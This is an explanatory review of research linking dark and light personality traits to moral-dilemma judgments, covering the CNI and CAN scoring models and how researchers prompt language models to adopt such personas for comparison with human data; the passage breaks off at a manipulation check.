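# Prompting language models to play dark or light personalities, and what it does to their moral choices

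## Dark and light personality traits and how they relate to moral choice in people

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer questions in character when a user tells it to. Psychologists have begun to use this in experiments. They tell a model to be a cruel or manipulative person, or a humane one, give it moral dilemmas, and compare its answers with those of people who have such traits. The comparison shows how much a few lines of instruction can change a model's moral choices, and whether they change them in the way a real difference in personality would.

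*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research on moral choice, reprints the following dilemma. You direct a hospital in a developing country. A foreign student volunteering there has caught a rare and highly contagious virus that kills children and old people. The only drug that stops the virus from spreading has severe side effects. The student will survive the virus, but the drug will kill her because she has an immune deficiency. Do you give her the drug?

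An experimenter can put this question to the same model twice, first after describing a callous schemer who feels no remorse, then after describing someone who respects every person's worth and never uses people as tools. Suppose the first character gives the drug and the second refuses. Only the description has changed, so it accounts for the difference, allowing for some randomness in the model's answers. It is harder to tell exactly what the description changed. The callous character may be counting the lives saved, giving little weight to the rule against killing, or favouring action over inaction whatever the case. The same uncertainty arises when a person gives the drug, and psychologists had studied it in people for years before anyone tested a machine.

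A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so an instruction placed before a question can change the whole reply. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a character with stated traits. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Researchers take the traits for these prompts from the study of human personality, which also provides the standard for judging whether the character chooses as a person with those traits would.

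### The traits and their questionnaires

The Dark Tetrad consists of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The first three make up the older Dark Triad. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a higher tolerance for morally questionable behaviors* describes Machiavellianism as involving manipulation, planned deceit, emotional coldness and a readiness to use others for gain, and psychopathy as involving impulsiveness, low empathy, shallow emotion, fearlessness and antisocial tendencies. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a need for admiration. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. In this research, psychologists treat all four as tendencies that ordinary people have to different degrees, not as diagnoses, and someone can score high on one and low on the rest.

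Narcissism is considered the mildest of the four dark traits. In *Dark versus Light Personality Types and Moral Choice*, Dickinson (2023) reviews earlier work that links narcissism to immoral conduct only under some conditions, but links psychopathy and Machiavellianism to it more consistently.

The Light Triad consists of three traits that contrast with the dark ones. Humanism means valuing the dignity and worth of each individual. Kantianism, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, means treating people as ends in themselves and never merely as a means to something else. Faith in humanity is the belief that people are fundamentally good.

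Nearly all the evidence on these traits comes from questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. The Dirty Dozen measures the Dark Triad with twelve statements, each rated on a five-point scale, and the Light Triad Scale measures the three light traits with another twelve. Sadism needs a separate scale. Psychopathy also has several longer questionnaires. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020) gave one of these, the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, to Chinese students in *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths in Chinese Culture?* The scale has 26 statements, rated on a six-point scale, and gives two subscores, primary psychopathy (callousness, manipulation and selfishness) and secondary psychopathy (emotional disturbance that leads to antisocial behaviour). Manipulative people may not describe themselves honestly,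 a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that later work add tests that do not depend on self-description.

The Light Triad and the Dark Triad are related, but they are not exact opposites. *Light and dark trait subtypes of human personality* (Neumann, Kaufman and colleagues, 2020) cites a correlation of −0.48 between the two sets of traits, whereas exact opposites would have a correlation close to −1. Squaring −0.48 shows that dark scores account for about a quarter of the variation in light scores. Some people are neither manipulative nor especially fond of humanity, and some care about others but are also quite vain.

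Neumann and colleagues also sorted people by their whole profile of scores. Among 35,270 visitors to a website that offers the questionnaires, 50 percent had light traits that clearly outweighed the dark ones, 7 percent had the opposite pattern, and 43 percent fell in between. We can't assume these shares hold for the general public, because the visitors had sought out a test of their own light and dark traits. The large middle group matters for writing persona prompts, because an instruction to be low in psychopathy describes a different character from an instruction to be high in humanism.

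Experiments with language models also use other trait schemes. HEXACO is a general model of personality with six dimensions, of which Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, modesty and low greed) matters most for morality. Neumann and colleagues point out that Honesty-Humility overlaps heavily with the traits above, since people with light traits tend to score high on it and people with dark traits tend to score low. Chinese research on moral character uses a separate scheme with a good personality dimension (integrity, altruism, tolerance and similar traits) and an evil one (cruelty, hypocrisy, treachery).

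*The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* treats the general dark factor, or D, as the single disposition from which Machiavellianism, sadism and the other dark traits arise, though each trait also has its own features. On this view, the core of a dark personality is how a person weighs their own benefit against other people's. If that is right, a prompt that names one dark trait might produce much the same character as one that names all four.

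### Norm sensitivity: the steadier finding

Older research on moral dilemmas found that people high in psychopathy chose the option that saves the most lives more often than other people did. Gawronski and Ng doubt that this means callous people care more about the greater good, and the standard trolley problem shows why their doubt is reasonable. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. Pulling the lever saves more lives, but it also breaks a norm against killing and requires acting rather than doing nothing. Someone might therefore pull it because they care a lot about the five people or because they care very little about the one.

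To separate these possibilities, researchers write each dilemma in several versions. A moral norm forbids the act in some versions and requires it in others, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. Norm sensitivity is how much a person's answers change with what the norm demands. Action preference is the tendency to act rather than not act, whatever the norms and consequences. Gawronski and colleagues' CNI model is a statistical model that estimates both, along with sensitivity to consequences, from the pattern of a person's answers.

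Li and colleagues gave 24 such dilemmas to 869 students from three colleges in Hunan, then compared the top fifth on the Levenson scale (174 students) with the bottom fifth (188 students). The table shows the average number of dilemmas of each kind, out of six, in which the students accepted the act. The last row is the sum of the four above it.

| Kind of dilemma | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
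|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | 2.46 | 3.00 |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | 1.56 | 2.18 |
| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | 4.51 | 3.91 |
| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | 3.60 | 3.21 |
| All 24 dilemmas | 12.13 | 12.30 |

The first row matches the old trolley finding. High scorers more often accepted an act that broke a norm but saved more people than it harmed (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). In the second row, they also more often accepted an act that broke a norm and did more harm than good, which is inconsistent with concern for the greater good. In the third row, they less often accepted an act that both followed the norm and served the greater good.

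The norm counted for less with the high scorers, whether it required or forbade an act. The low scorers accepted about two more acts out of six when a norm required the act than when a norm forbade it. For the high scorers, the gap was about one. The two groups accepted almost the same number of acts overall. Fitting the CNI model confirms this reading. The groups differed strongly in norm sensitivity (p < .001), but not significantly in sensitivity to consequences (p = .24) or in action preference (p = .76).

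One flaw in the comparison is that men made up 45 percent of the high-psychopathy group but 28 percent of the low one. Gawronski and Ng found markedly higher norm sensitivity in women across other studies, so some of the gap might reflect sex rather than psychopathy. This is less of a concern here because Li and colleagues found no significant sex difference among their own students. Comparing only the highest and lowest fifths also makes the contrast look starker than it would across all the students.

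Gawronski and Ng found a similar pattern in a wider review. They gathered 67 studies that had used the CNI model, with 16,532 participants, and pooled the results of those that had measured psychopathy. They count a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. Psychopathy correlated at −0.45 with norm sensitivity (95 percent confidence interval −0.53 to −0.37). Its correlation with sensitivity to consequences was small and negative, at −0.15, contrary to the old picture of psychopaths as cool-headed maximisers of welfare. Gawronski was reviewing his own method, but the studies came from several research groups and from countries as different as China, Poland and the United States.

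*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people with a publicly preregistered plan, divided psychopathy into four facets. Low norm sensitivity was associated with the interpersonal facet, which includes lying and manipulation, and the affective facet, which includes callousness and lack of remorse. The other two facets, impulsiveness and delinquency, mattered less. This fits another result in the review: in four American studies, people with more empathic concern showed higher norm sensitivity but no reliable difference on the other two measures.

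There is an old dispute over whether psychopathic people fail to grasp moral norms or grasp them and don't care. Gawronski and Ng describe an American study that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people fully know the norms, their answers about society should match everyone else's. But people high in psychopathy differed from the rest in their own standards for following norms, and their picture of what society expects was also somewhat different.

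Psychopathy is only one of the dark traits, and far fewer studies cover the full set. *Associations of Aversive (‘dark’) Traits and Affiliative (‘light’) Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024) is the closest match to the experiments on language models. This preregistered exploratory study measured all four dark and all three light traits in 676 British participants and applied the CNI model. Sensitivity to norms was lower in people with higher Dark Tetrad totals and higher in people with higher Light Triad totals. Neither total was significantly associated with action preference or sensitivity to consequences.

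When the researchers analyzed the traits separately, only sadism predicted anything. It predicted lower norm sensitivity, as expected, and higher sensitivity to consequences, which is surprising because people who enjoy others' pain seem unlikely to care about the general welfare. The dark traits overlap so much that it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. The analysis was also exploratory, so the surprising finding needs to be tested in a second sample before anyone builds on it, and the results for the total scores are safer to rely on.

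Honesty-Humility offers a separate check on findings from the dark and light scales because it is measured with a different questionnaire, built for a different purpose. Two German studies, with 142 and 249 participants, and two preregistered American studies, with about 270 participants each, found that people higher in this trait were more sensitive to norms, as the dark and light scales would suggest.

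### Action preference: a link that comes and goes

In the pooled data, people higher in psychopathy have, on average, a slightly weaker preference for inaction (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.21 to −0.11). But psychopathy accounts for under 3 percent of the variation in this preference, compared with about 20 percent of the variation in norm sensitivity, and several samples of Chinese, American and British participants did not show the link. The wording of the question matters more. Gawronski and Ng calculate that people prefer inaction more when asked whether they *would* perform an act than when asked whether the act is acceptable (correlation 0.22).

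Correlations with preference for inaction are weak partly because the CNI dilemmas measure it unreliably. When American online workers took the dilemmas twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.84 for norm sensitivity but only 0.41 for preference for inaction. A measure that unstable will correlate weakly with anything. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. For psychopathy, this changes the pooled correlations to about −0.50 with norm sensitivity and −0.25 with preference for inaction, which narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it.

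The kind of psychopathy may matter too. *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study in which Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Zuzanna Farny gave 702 Polish participants three psychopathy questionnaires and 48 dilemmas. A higher score on every psychopathy measure was associated with lower norm sensitivity. Most measures were also associated with greater readiness to act, but boldness was not.

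Dickinson approached the question from economics, with simpler dilemmas and a much larger sample. He recruited participants online in the United States and Britain and kept 2,463 after attention checks. They filled in short scales for all seven dark and light traits, then decided whether to pull the lever in six versions of the trolley problem. In the two familiar versions, pulling the lever killed one person to save either five or two. In two others, it saved either five people or one and harmed nobody. In the last two, it killed as many people as it saved, either one or five.

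Humanism and faith in humanity predicted choosing the option that saves more lives, but dark traits did not. This goes against both the older literature and Dickinson's own preregistered hypothesis. The swapping versions reveal action preference because pulling the lever there achieves nothing except to make the person responsible for a death. All four dark traits predicted a greater likelihood of pulling it, while the light traits made no significant difference.

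When pulling the lever would save the victims without harming anyone else, people high in psychopathy or sadism were more likely than others to leave it alone and let the victims die, while people high in humanism or faith in humanity were less likely to do so. A preference for action could explain the previous result, but someone who simply liked to act would have pulled the lever here too. Indifference to who lives and who dies would explain both errors better. So would careless answering, although Dickinson had already removed about a hundred people who failed the attention checks.

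His participants also made choices with real money. In one task, they divided money between themselves and another person. Each dark trait predicted a more selfish division, and each light trait predicted a more generous one. In another task, they flipped a coin ten times in private and received 15 cents for every head they reported, so they could lie without being caught. Participants with higher total dark-trait scores reported more heads. Light traits did not predict fewer reported heads, which is another sign that the two sets of traits are not simply opposites.

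Dickinson found, on the other hand, that people's choices in the trolley problems did not predict what they reported in the coin task. Participants who let imaginary people die for no reason reported no more heads than anyone else. This is a reason for caution about hypothetical dilemmas in general, since they may measure something real about a person and still fail to predict how that person behaves when money is at stake.

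Dickinson's results differed by country, though he had not set out to study this. When he split the sample, his main supported results (less generosity and more reported heads with dark traits, more needless deaths with sadism) came from the American half. Each half had over 1,200 people, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the difference. Preference for action also varies with culture, apart from any dark trait. Gawronski and Ng report that Japanese participants lean further towards inaction than Americans do. A researcher who wants to know whether a dark persona acts like a dark person therefore has to consider which people, in which country, to compare it with.

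All of these studies show which traits and choices go together, but not whether the traits cause the choices, because researchers can't randomly assign personalities to people. Dickinson acknowledges this limit in his own study. With a language model, experimenters can assign traits at will.

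## How moral-dilemma answers are split into consequences, norms and action

If a language model accepts the killing in a trolley problem more often under a dark persona, the increase doesn't show whether the persona changed the model's concern for outcomes, its respect for norms or its readiness to act. Gawronski and Ng illustrate the difficulty with the footbridge problem, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In their reversed version, the man is already falling, his body will stop the trolley, and you could save him by grabbing his arm. Following the norm now requires action, while saving the five requires doing nothing. Someone who refuses to push the man but grabs his arm follows the norm in both versions, whereas someone who refuses to push him and also lets him fall may simply dislike intervening. Both give the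 same answer to the original problem, so that answer alone doesn't reveal which motive is behind it.

### Four versions of one dilemma

Every CNI dilemma includes this reversal. The case of the infected student, whom a drug would kill, has four versions. In two, the hospital director could give her the drug. In the other two, the student will die of the virus unless the director sends her home from quarantine for treatment, which risks spreading the infection.

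| The act | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Give her the drug that stops the virus but kills her (a norm forbids it) | The virus kills children and old people | The virus causes severe stomach cramps |
| Take her out of quarantine to save her life (a norm requires it) | The virus causes severe stomach cramps in others | The virus kills children and old people |

The norm concerns the immediate effect on the student. In the top row, the director can kill her or leave her alone, and in the bottom row, the director can save her or leave her to die. The consequences are the total effect on everyone, including the student. Only the top left version has the structure of a trolley problem.

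The idea came from a real case in 2014, when Kent Brantly, an American doctor, caught Ebola in Liberia and Americans argued over whether bringing him home for treatment was worth the risk of an outbreak. The original set has 24 dilemmas based on six such scenarios, and a later set has 48 based on twelve. Each respondent therefore gives six or twelve answers of each kind, depending on the set.

### The CNI equations

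The CNI model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences, so the respondent acts only if the benefits exceed the harms. If the consequences don't determine the answer, it follows the norm with probability N. If the norm doesn't determine it either, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction, and below 0.5 a preference for action.

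Let R be the probability that neither consequences nor norms settle the answer and the respondent acts anyway:

R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When a norm forbids a beneficial act, a yes can come from following the consequences, with probability C, or from the last step, with probability R, so the rate of action is C + R. When the forbidden act does more harm than good, only the last step can produce a yes. When a norm requires the act, a yes can also come from following the norm, with probability (1 − C)N.

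For example, a respondent with C = 0.20, N = 0.30 and I = 0.50 has R = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28. The table gives this respondent's rates of action with these values, then after N falls to 0, and then after I also falls to 0.40.

| Kind of dilemma | Rate of action | Starting values | N = 0 | N = 0, I = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, beneficial | C + R | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Forbidden, costly | R | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
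| Required, beneficial | C + (1 − C)N + R | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Required, costly | (1 − C)N + R | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

With N at zero, the character accepts 60 percent of the trolley-like acts instead of 48 percent. C has not changed, so the character is no more concerned with the greater good, although it would count as more "utilitarian" on the usual reading of trolley problems. The other rows show that it also accepts more killings that do more harm than good, and passes up more chances to save the student when saving her is also best for everyone.

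Lowering I to 0.40 raises the rate in every row by 0.08. The trolley-like rate is now 0.20 higher than at the start. Indifference to norms contributes 0.12 of that increase, readiness to act contributes 0.08, and concern for outcomes contributes nothing.

A real increase in concern for outcomes could also have produced the rate of 0.60, if C rose to about 0.38 while N and I stayed at their starting values. But the rate for forbidden acts that do more harm than good would then fall to 0.22, whereas indifference to norms raises it to 0.40.

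Researchers estimate C, N and I from the four observed rates, using a program that searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. Because there are four rates and only three unknowns, one prediction can be used to check the model. The benefits should raise acceptance by the same amount, C, whether the norm forbids or requires the act. To test whether two groups differ in N, for example, researchers refit the model with N forced to be equal in both. If the fit is significantly worse, they conclude that the groups differ in N.

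### The CAN scores

Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, replaced this fitting procedure with simple subtraction. Call the four rates of action p1 to p4, in the order of the rows above. Then:

- C = [(p1 − p2) + (p3 − p4)] / 2
- N = [(p3 − p1) + (p4 − p2)] / 2
- A = (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4) / 4

C is how much more often the respondent acts when the benefits outweigh the harms than when they don't. N is how much more often the respondent acts when a norm requires the act than when one forbids it. A is how often the respondent acts overall, so a high score means a readiness to act.

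For the starting values in the table, these formulas give C = 0.20, N = 0.24 and A = 0.50. C matches its CNI value but N does not, because the two methods define N differently. In CAN, N is the rate of acting when the norm requires it minus the rate when the norm forbids it. In the CNI model, N is the share of answers that follow the norm among those not determined by consequences. Dividing the CAN value by 1 − C (0.24 / 0.80) gives the CNI value, 0.30.

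Liu and Liao rescored the ten studies in the original CNI paper and found these relations in the real data. Comparisons between groups were almost the same under both methods, although a few weak effects were no longer significant with CAN. Either method can therefore usually show whether two characters differ, but comparing N scores across studies requires checking how each was calculated.

CAN and the CNI model also treat defiance of norms differently. A character might accept 60% of the beneficial acts and 40% of the costly acts that a norm forbids, but only 40% and 20% of those that a norm requires. CAN gives this character an N of −0.20. In the CNI model, N can't go below zero, so the best fit is N = 0, C = 0.20 and I of about 0.63. A character who goes against the norms would therefore look like one who ignores them and prefers to do nothing. This is a real possibility with a language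 model told to play a villain.

A floor at zero can also inflate averages when researchers fit the CNI model to each person separately. If someone has no sensitivity to norms, chance will sometimes push their estimate above zero but can never push it below. Feng and Liu (2022), in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making*, compared the two methods on the answers of Polish language students and found an average N of 0.31 with the CNI model and 0.20 with CAN. The average C under CAN was 0.24, and dividing 0.20 by 0.76 (1 − 0.24) gives about 0.26, so the difference in definition explains around half of the gap. The floor probably explains much of the rest.

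Feng and Liu call the higher figures overestimates and warn of false positives. Half of the students had read the dilemmas in a foreign language, and these students had a significantly lower N under the CNI model (p = .027) but not under CAN (p = .109). For this comparison, Feng and Liu had dropped 120 of the 634 students, whose answers caused errors or fitted the CNI model poorly. When they scored all 634 with CAN and adjusted for language skill and comprehension, the difference was significant under CAN too (p = .010), so the result depended on the choice of participants and adjustments as well as the method.

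CAN has its own trap, which concerns A. Substituting the CNI equations into the formula for A gives:

A = 0.5 + (1 − C)(1 − N)(0.5 − I)

A and I therefore fall on opposite sides of 0.5, as Liu and Liao found, but A also depends on N. For a character with C = 0.20 and I = 0.20, a strong preference for action, lowering N from 0.30 to 0 raises A from 0.67 to 0.74, even though I is unchanged. This happens because fewer answers follow the norm, so more reach the last step, which depends on the preference for action. When a dark persona has both a lower N and a higher A, part of the rise in A may therefore come from the fall in N. Gawronski and Ng recommend controlling for the other two CAN scores when testing any one, because the three are often highly correlated.

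### What a trolley score is made of

The CAN scores also show how the trolley-like rate of action, U, depends on each part. The overall rate of action is A. Beneficial acts have a rate C/2 above that average, because they are C above the costly ones. Forbidden acts have a rate N/2 below it. A trolley problem is both beneficial and forbidden, so:

U = A + C/2 − N/2

For the starting values, U = 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.48, which matches the table. The formula is exact if consequences make the same difference to forbidden acts as to required ones, that is, if p1 − p2 equals p3 − p4. Otherwise it is off by a quarter of the gap between those two differences.

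Among the Chinese students described earlier, the high-psychopathy group accepted 50 percent of the trolley-like acts and the low-psychopathy group 41 percent. From all four rates, the formula gives similar figures of 49.5 and 41.0 percent. The high scorers' weaker sensitivity to norms accounts for the whole gap. Their lower N (0.16 versus 0.34) added 9.0 percentage points to their rate, their slightly higher A added 0.7, and their lower C subtracted 1.2.

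U can also stay the same while its parts change. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut. Thinking about reasons reliably raised norm sensitivity across three experiments. But in the first experiment, which had 165 participants, the trolley-like dilemmas alone showed no significant difference between the groups (p = .64).

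The wording of the question can hide changes in the same way. Asking people whether they *would* do something strengthens their preference for inaction, which lowers U, and reduces their norm sensitivity (a correlation of −0.15 in the pooled studies), which raises U. A study that asks a language model what it would do therefore needs a human comparison that used the same question.

Even the familiar trolley problems differ in what predicts people's answers. Gawronski and Ng reanalyzed data from Paruzel-Czachura and Farny's Polish participants, who had also answered two trolley problems. Sensitivity to consequences was more closely tied to pulling the lever, while sensitivity to norms was more closely tied to refusing to push the man off the bridge. Preference for inaction predicted answers only to the footbridge problem.

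### Objections to the CNI model

In two critiques of the CNI model, published in 2020 and 2021, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argue that participants often don't see the dilemmas as the designers do. In one version of a transplant scenario, someone could kill a comatose patient, who will die anyway, and use the organs to help five people with unspecified health problems. The designers count this as an act whose harm exceeds its benefit. But a reader may well assume that anyone who needs a new organ is gravely ill, so the killing would save five lives. If the reader approves of it for that reason, the answer lowers C, even though the reader was thinking about consequences.

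Gawronski and Ng reply that the CNI model describes patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them. A high N means that the answers conform to a norm, whether or not the person had the norm in mind. An analysis of the individual scenarios also found that answers changed with norms and consequences as intended in all but one. The exception was a scenario about an abduction, which the researchers who ran the analysis advised others to drop.

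This reply justifies using the scores to describe behaviour. That is all anyone needs from a language model, since what it "thinks" about a norm is even harder to establish than what a person thinks. The reply does less to justify the way people talk about the scores, because a low C may come from a different reading of the facts rather than from indifference to outcomes.

Another complaint concerns what Baron and Goodwin call "perverse" responses, in which a respondent accepts an act that both the norm and the consequences count against, or refuses one that both support. These answers are common. Feng and Liu report that Polish students who read the dilemmas in their own language accepted 26 percent of the first kind of act and refused 29 percent of the second. They suspect that respondents misunderstood, and propose reporting the two rates as separate scores.

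Gawronski and Ng reject the word "perverse" because it puts the researchers' moral opinions above the participants'. Someone may refuse an act that both consequences and norms support because they are strongly reluctant to act, or accept one that both oppose because they don't care about morality. Gawronski and Ng concede, however, that the CNI model needs such answers to estimate I. If a respondent never gives any, the data don't show what that person does when neither consequences nor norms settle the matter.

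Careless answers can also lower N, which could be mistaken for a sign of a dark character. Suppose a respondent answers 30 percent of the dilemmas by tossing a coin. In CAN, C and N both shrink to 70 percent of their true values, and A moves towards 0.5. In the worked example, N would drop from 0.24 to 0.17 and C from 0.20 to 0.14, with no change of character. Random answering is therefore a poor explanation if a persona lowers N but leaves C unchanged.

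Another weakness is that the CNI model puts consequences before norms, even though a model that starts with norms fits any set of answers equally well. In the worked example, reversing the order changes C from 0.20 to 0.26 and N from 0.30 to 0.24, so the same answers appear to come from someone guided mainly by consequences rather than by norms. Liu and Liao consider this the most serious flaw, and add that people wouldn't experience a dilemma as a dilemma if they considered one principle at a time.

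The CNI model isn't meant to describe a train of thought, so the psychological objection doesn't apply to it. The arithmetic is still a problem for claims that a character cares more about norms than about outcomes, but it matters much less for comparisons between groups. When the model's developers reanalyzed the data from their original paper with the order of consequences and norms reversed, all the results held.

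The assumption that N is the same for both kinds of norm has proved harder to defend. People generally think it worse to kill someone than to let someone die, so a norm that forbids killing may have more force than one that requires a rescue. Gawronski and Ng answer that the I parameter captures this asymmetry. But if the two kinds of norm differ in strength, a single N may still be distorted, and researchers can't tell from the ordinary CNI dilemmas whether it is.

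Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer let participants skip dilemmas, which gave them enough information to estimate N separately for each kind of norm. The two values differed, but the effect was unexpectedly stronger for required acts. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, because 74 percent of the skips came from dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences conflict. They still accept that the concern is justified and that it also applies to CAN. They are working on a method that would avoid both this assumption and the fixed order of the steps.

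There is no outside standard to settle these disputes. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or tested measures of life-and-death moral decisions. It found no measure good enough to serve as a gold standard and little work on how the measures relate to one another.

The best evidence that norm sensitivity (N) reflects more than a style of answering questionnaires comes from the two American studies that also measured Honesty-Humility. Participants predicted 70 coin tosses and could lie about how many they got right. In one study the three best performers each won $50, and in the other each correct prediction earned ten cents for charity. Gawronski and Ng report that people with higher N were less likely to cheat in both studies. Dickinson, by contrast, had found no link between trolley answers and a similar coin task, which suggests that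 it is useful to separate N from the other influences on those answers.

### When the respondent is a language model

In a human study, each person usually answers each dilemma once, so a rate of 0.48 reflects disagreement between people. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an experimenter can give it the same dilemma a hundred times and count the yeses. The equations stay the same, but the rate now describes variation in one respondent's answers. A rate of 0.50 may mean that the model gives mixed answers to every dilemma, or that it always says yes to half of them and no to the other half.

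The CNI model can fail to estimate all three of its parameters when a language model answers very consistently. If every answer follows the consequences, C is 1 and 1 − C is zero, so N and I drop out of the equations and cannot be estimated, however many more such answers are collected. If every answer follows the norm, I drops out in the same way. Pooling the answers of many people usually prevents this, because people disagree and make mistakes, but pooling a hundred identical answers does not help. CAN still gives a score in these cases, which is a good reason to use it for language models.

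Repetition can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose a language model always accepts three of the six dilemmas of one kind and always refuses the other three. After 100 runs there are 600 answers, with an acceptance rate of 0.50. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.02. But the answers cover only six dilemmas, and the standard error for six independent answers is 0.20, ten times as large. More runs would shrink the smaller figure without showing how the model would handle a seventh dilemma. Finding that out requires new dilemmas, and a claim about dark personas in general also requires several wordings of the persona prompt.

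Effect sizes can also mislead when comparing a language model with people. Psychologists often divide a difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Among the Polish students, the standard deviation of N under CAN was about 0.3, so a fall of 0.15 would be half a standard deviation, a medium effect. If the standard deviation across runs of a language model is only 0.05, the same fall is three standard deviations, even though the answers have changed by the same amount. Comparisons between a prompted character and people should therefore use the raw scores or the four rates of action.

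Language models sometimes refuse to answer a dilemma, which participants in the standard human studies can't do. If models refuse mostly when the norm and the consequences conflict, as people did when Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let them skip dilemmas, then discarding the refusals removes the responses that are most informative about C and N. Counting each refusal as a decision not to act would instead lower A and make a cautious model appear to prefer inaction on moral grounds.

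## How a model is prompted to take on a dark or light personality

An experimenter gives a language model a personality by writing a persona prompt, which can be a single word or several paragraphs. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, published the prompts they gave to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, which newer models have since surpassed. They used the Chinese scheme of good and evil personality, which has four good traits (integrity, altruism, kindness and tolerance) and four evil ones (cruelty, hypocrisy, slander and treachery).

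### A prompt built from definitions

The prompt for an evil character first defines each trait, such as cruelty as a tendency to behave ruthlessly and inhumanely, and treachery as a tendency to be disloyal and not return favours. It then explains that someone who has the tendency is high in the trait and someone who lacks it is low. Next, it tells the model to play a character high in cruelty, hypocrisy, slander and treachery, and to answer a series of questions as that character would.

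Two notes then come before the questions. The first says that the situations will not really happen and that the model should answer as each one requires. The second says that the model has its own stance and should answer based on the character's traits.

Without the definitions, a word like "treachery" could suggest anything from spying to adultery. The levels let an experimenter change "high" to "low" for one trait and leave the rest of the text alone, so any difference in the answers comes from that word. Four traits at two levels make 16 possible characters on each side. The two notes probably reduce refusals and noncommittal answers, which chatbots often give to questions about killing. They also make it clear that nothing is at stake, though people who answer hypothetical dilemmas know this too.

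Jiao and colleagues wrote separate prompts for good and evil traits, so no character received both. Many real people have a mixture of the two, as did the large middle group in Neumann and colleagues' sample.

One line of the published English prompt appears to be mistranslated. It defines tolerance as a tendency to be generous and forgiving, then states that a person high in tolerance is "not inclined" to be like this. In the Chinese original, Jiao and colleagues define tolerance by its opposite, a tendency to fuss over petty gains and losses (斤斤计较), so it correctly describes the tolerant person as lacking that tendency. Anyone who reuses the English version should fix this line first.

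### Labels, adjectives and portraits

The simplest persona prompt is a bare label. In *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026) gave 12 models short persona descriptions, such as a woman, a 72-year-old pensioner or a religious Buddhist. They then measured the models' Dark Triad traits with a standard questionnaire.

Labels are quick to write but carry associations the experimenter may not want. The 54-year-old in this experiment was a "senior-expert" and averaged 3.44 out of 5 on narcissism, compared with 3.10 for a 36-year-old employee and 2.80 for the pensioner. Kratzke and colleagues suspect that the job description, rather than the age, raised the score. A label like "psychopath" would probably be worse, since it could evoke serial killers from film and fiction.

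Adjectives give finer control. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) worked with the Big Five, a widely used model of personality whose dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They started from an existing list of adjectives that mark the high and low ends of each dimension, such as "talkative" for high extraversion and "silent" for low extraversion. A trained psychometrician added adjectives where the list had gaps, bringing the total to 104.

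A qualifier such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely" then sets the strength. Including the adjective on its own, there are four strengths in each direction and a neutral midpoint, for nine levels in total. Serapio-García and colleagues tested the method on four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, after excluding models whose answers to personality questionnaires were too unreliable.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) puts the same adjectives in the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation. It checks the result with a Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements, 60 for each dimension. The Big Five has no dark traits, but people with high Dark Triad scores tend to be low in agreeableness, so adjectives that describe a disagreeable person are a rough substitute for dark ones.

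Researchers can also turn a set of questionnaire scores into a written portrait. One portrait in *Agentic Society* (2024) addresses the model as someone who scores high in extraversion, thrives in social settings and makes friends easily, then describes the character's agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. In the same project, a model in character sometimes picked answers at random when it took a 120-item questionnaire. Requiring it to explain each choice solved the problem.

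The best form depends on the research question. Definitions with levels work well for isolating one trait. Graded adjectives can show whether a slightly cruel character gives slightly different answers from a kind one, or whether the answers change all at once at some point on the scale. A portrait could be based on a real participant's scores, so that researchers could compare the model's answers with that person's. But a portrait adds details that no questionnaire measured, such as the "zest for life" of the extravert in *Agentic Society*, and those details may affect the answers.

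### Did the prompts change the scores?

Before giving the models any dilemmas, Jiao and colleagues ran a manipulation check, a test of whether the prompt had changed the intended trait. They scored each model from 1 to 5 on every trait, with the trait set high, set low, or with no persona prompt. Most of the averages for the high and low settings come from nearly 400 runs, and those without a prompt come from nearly 200.

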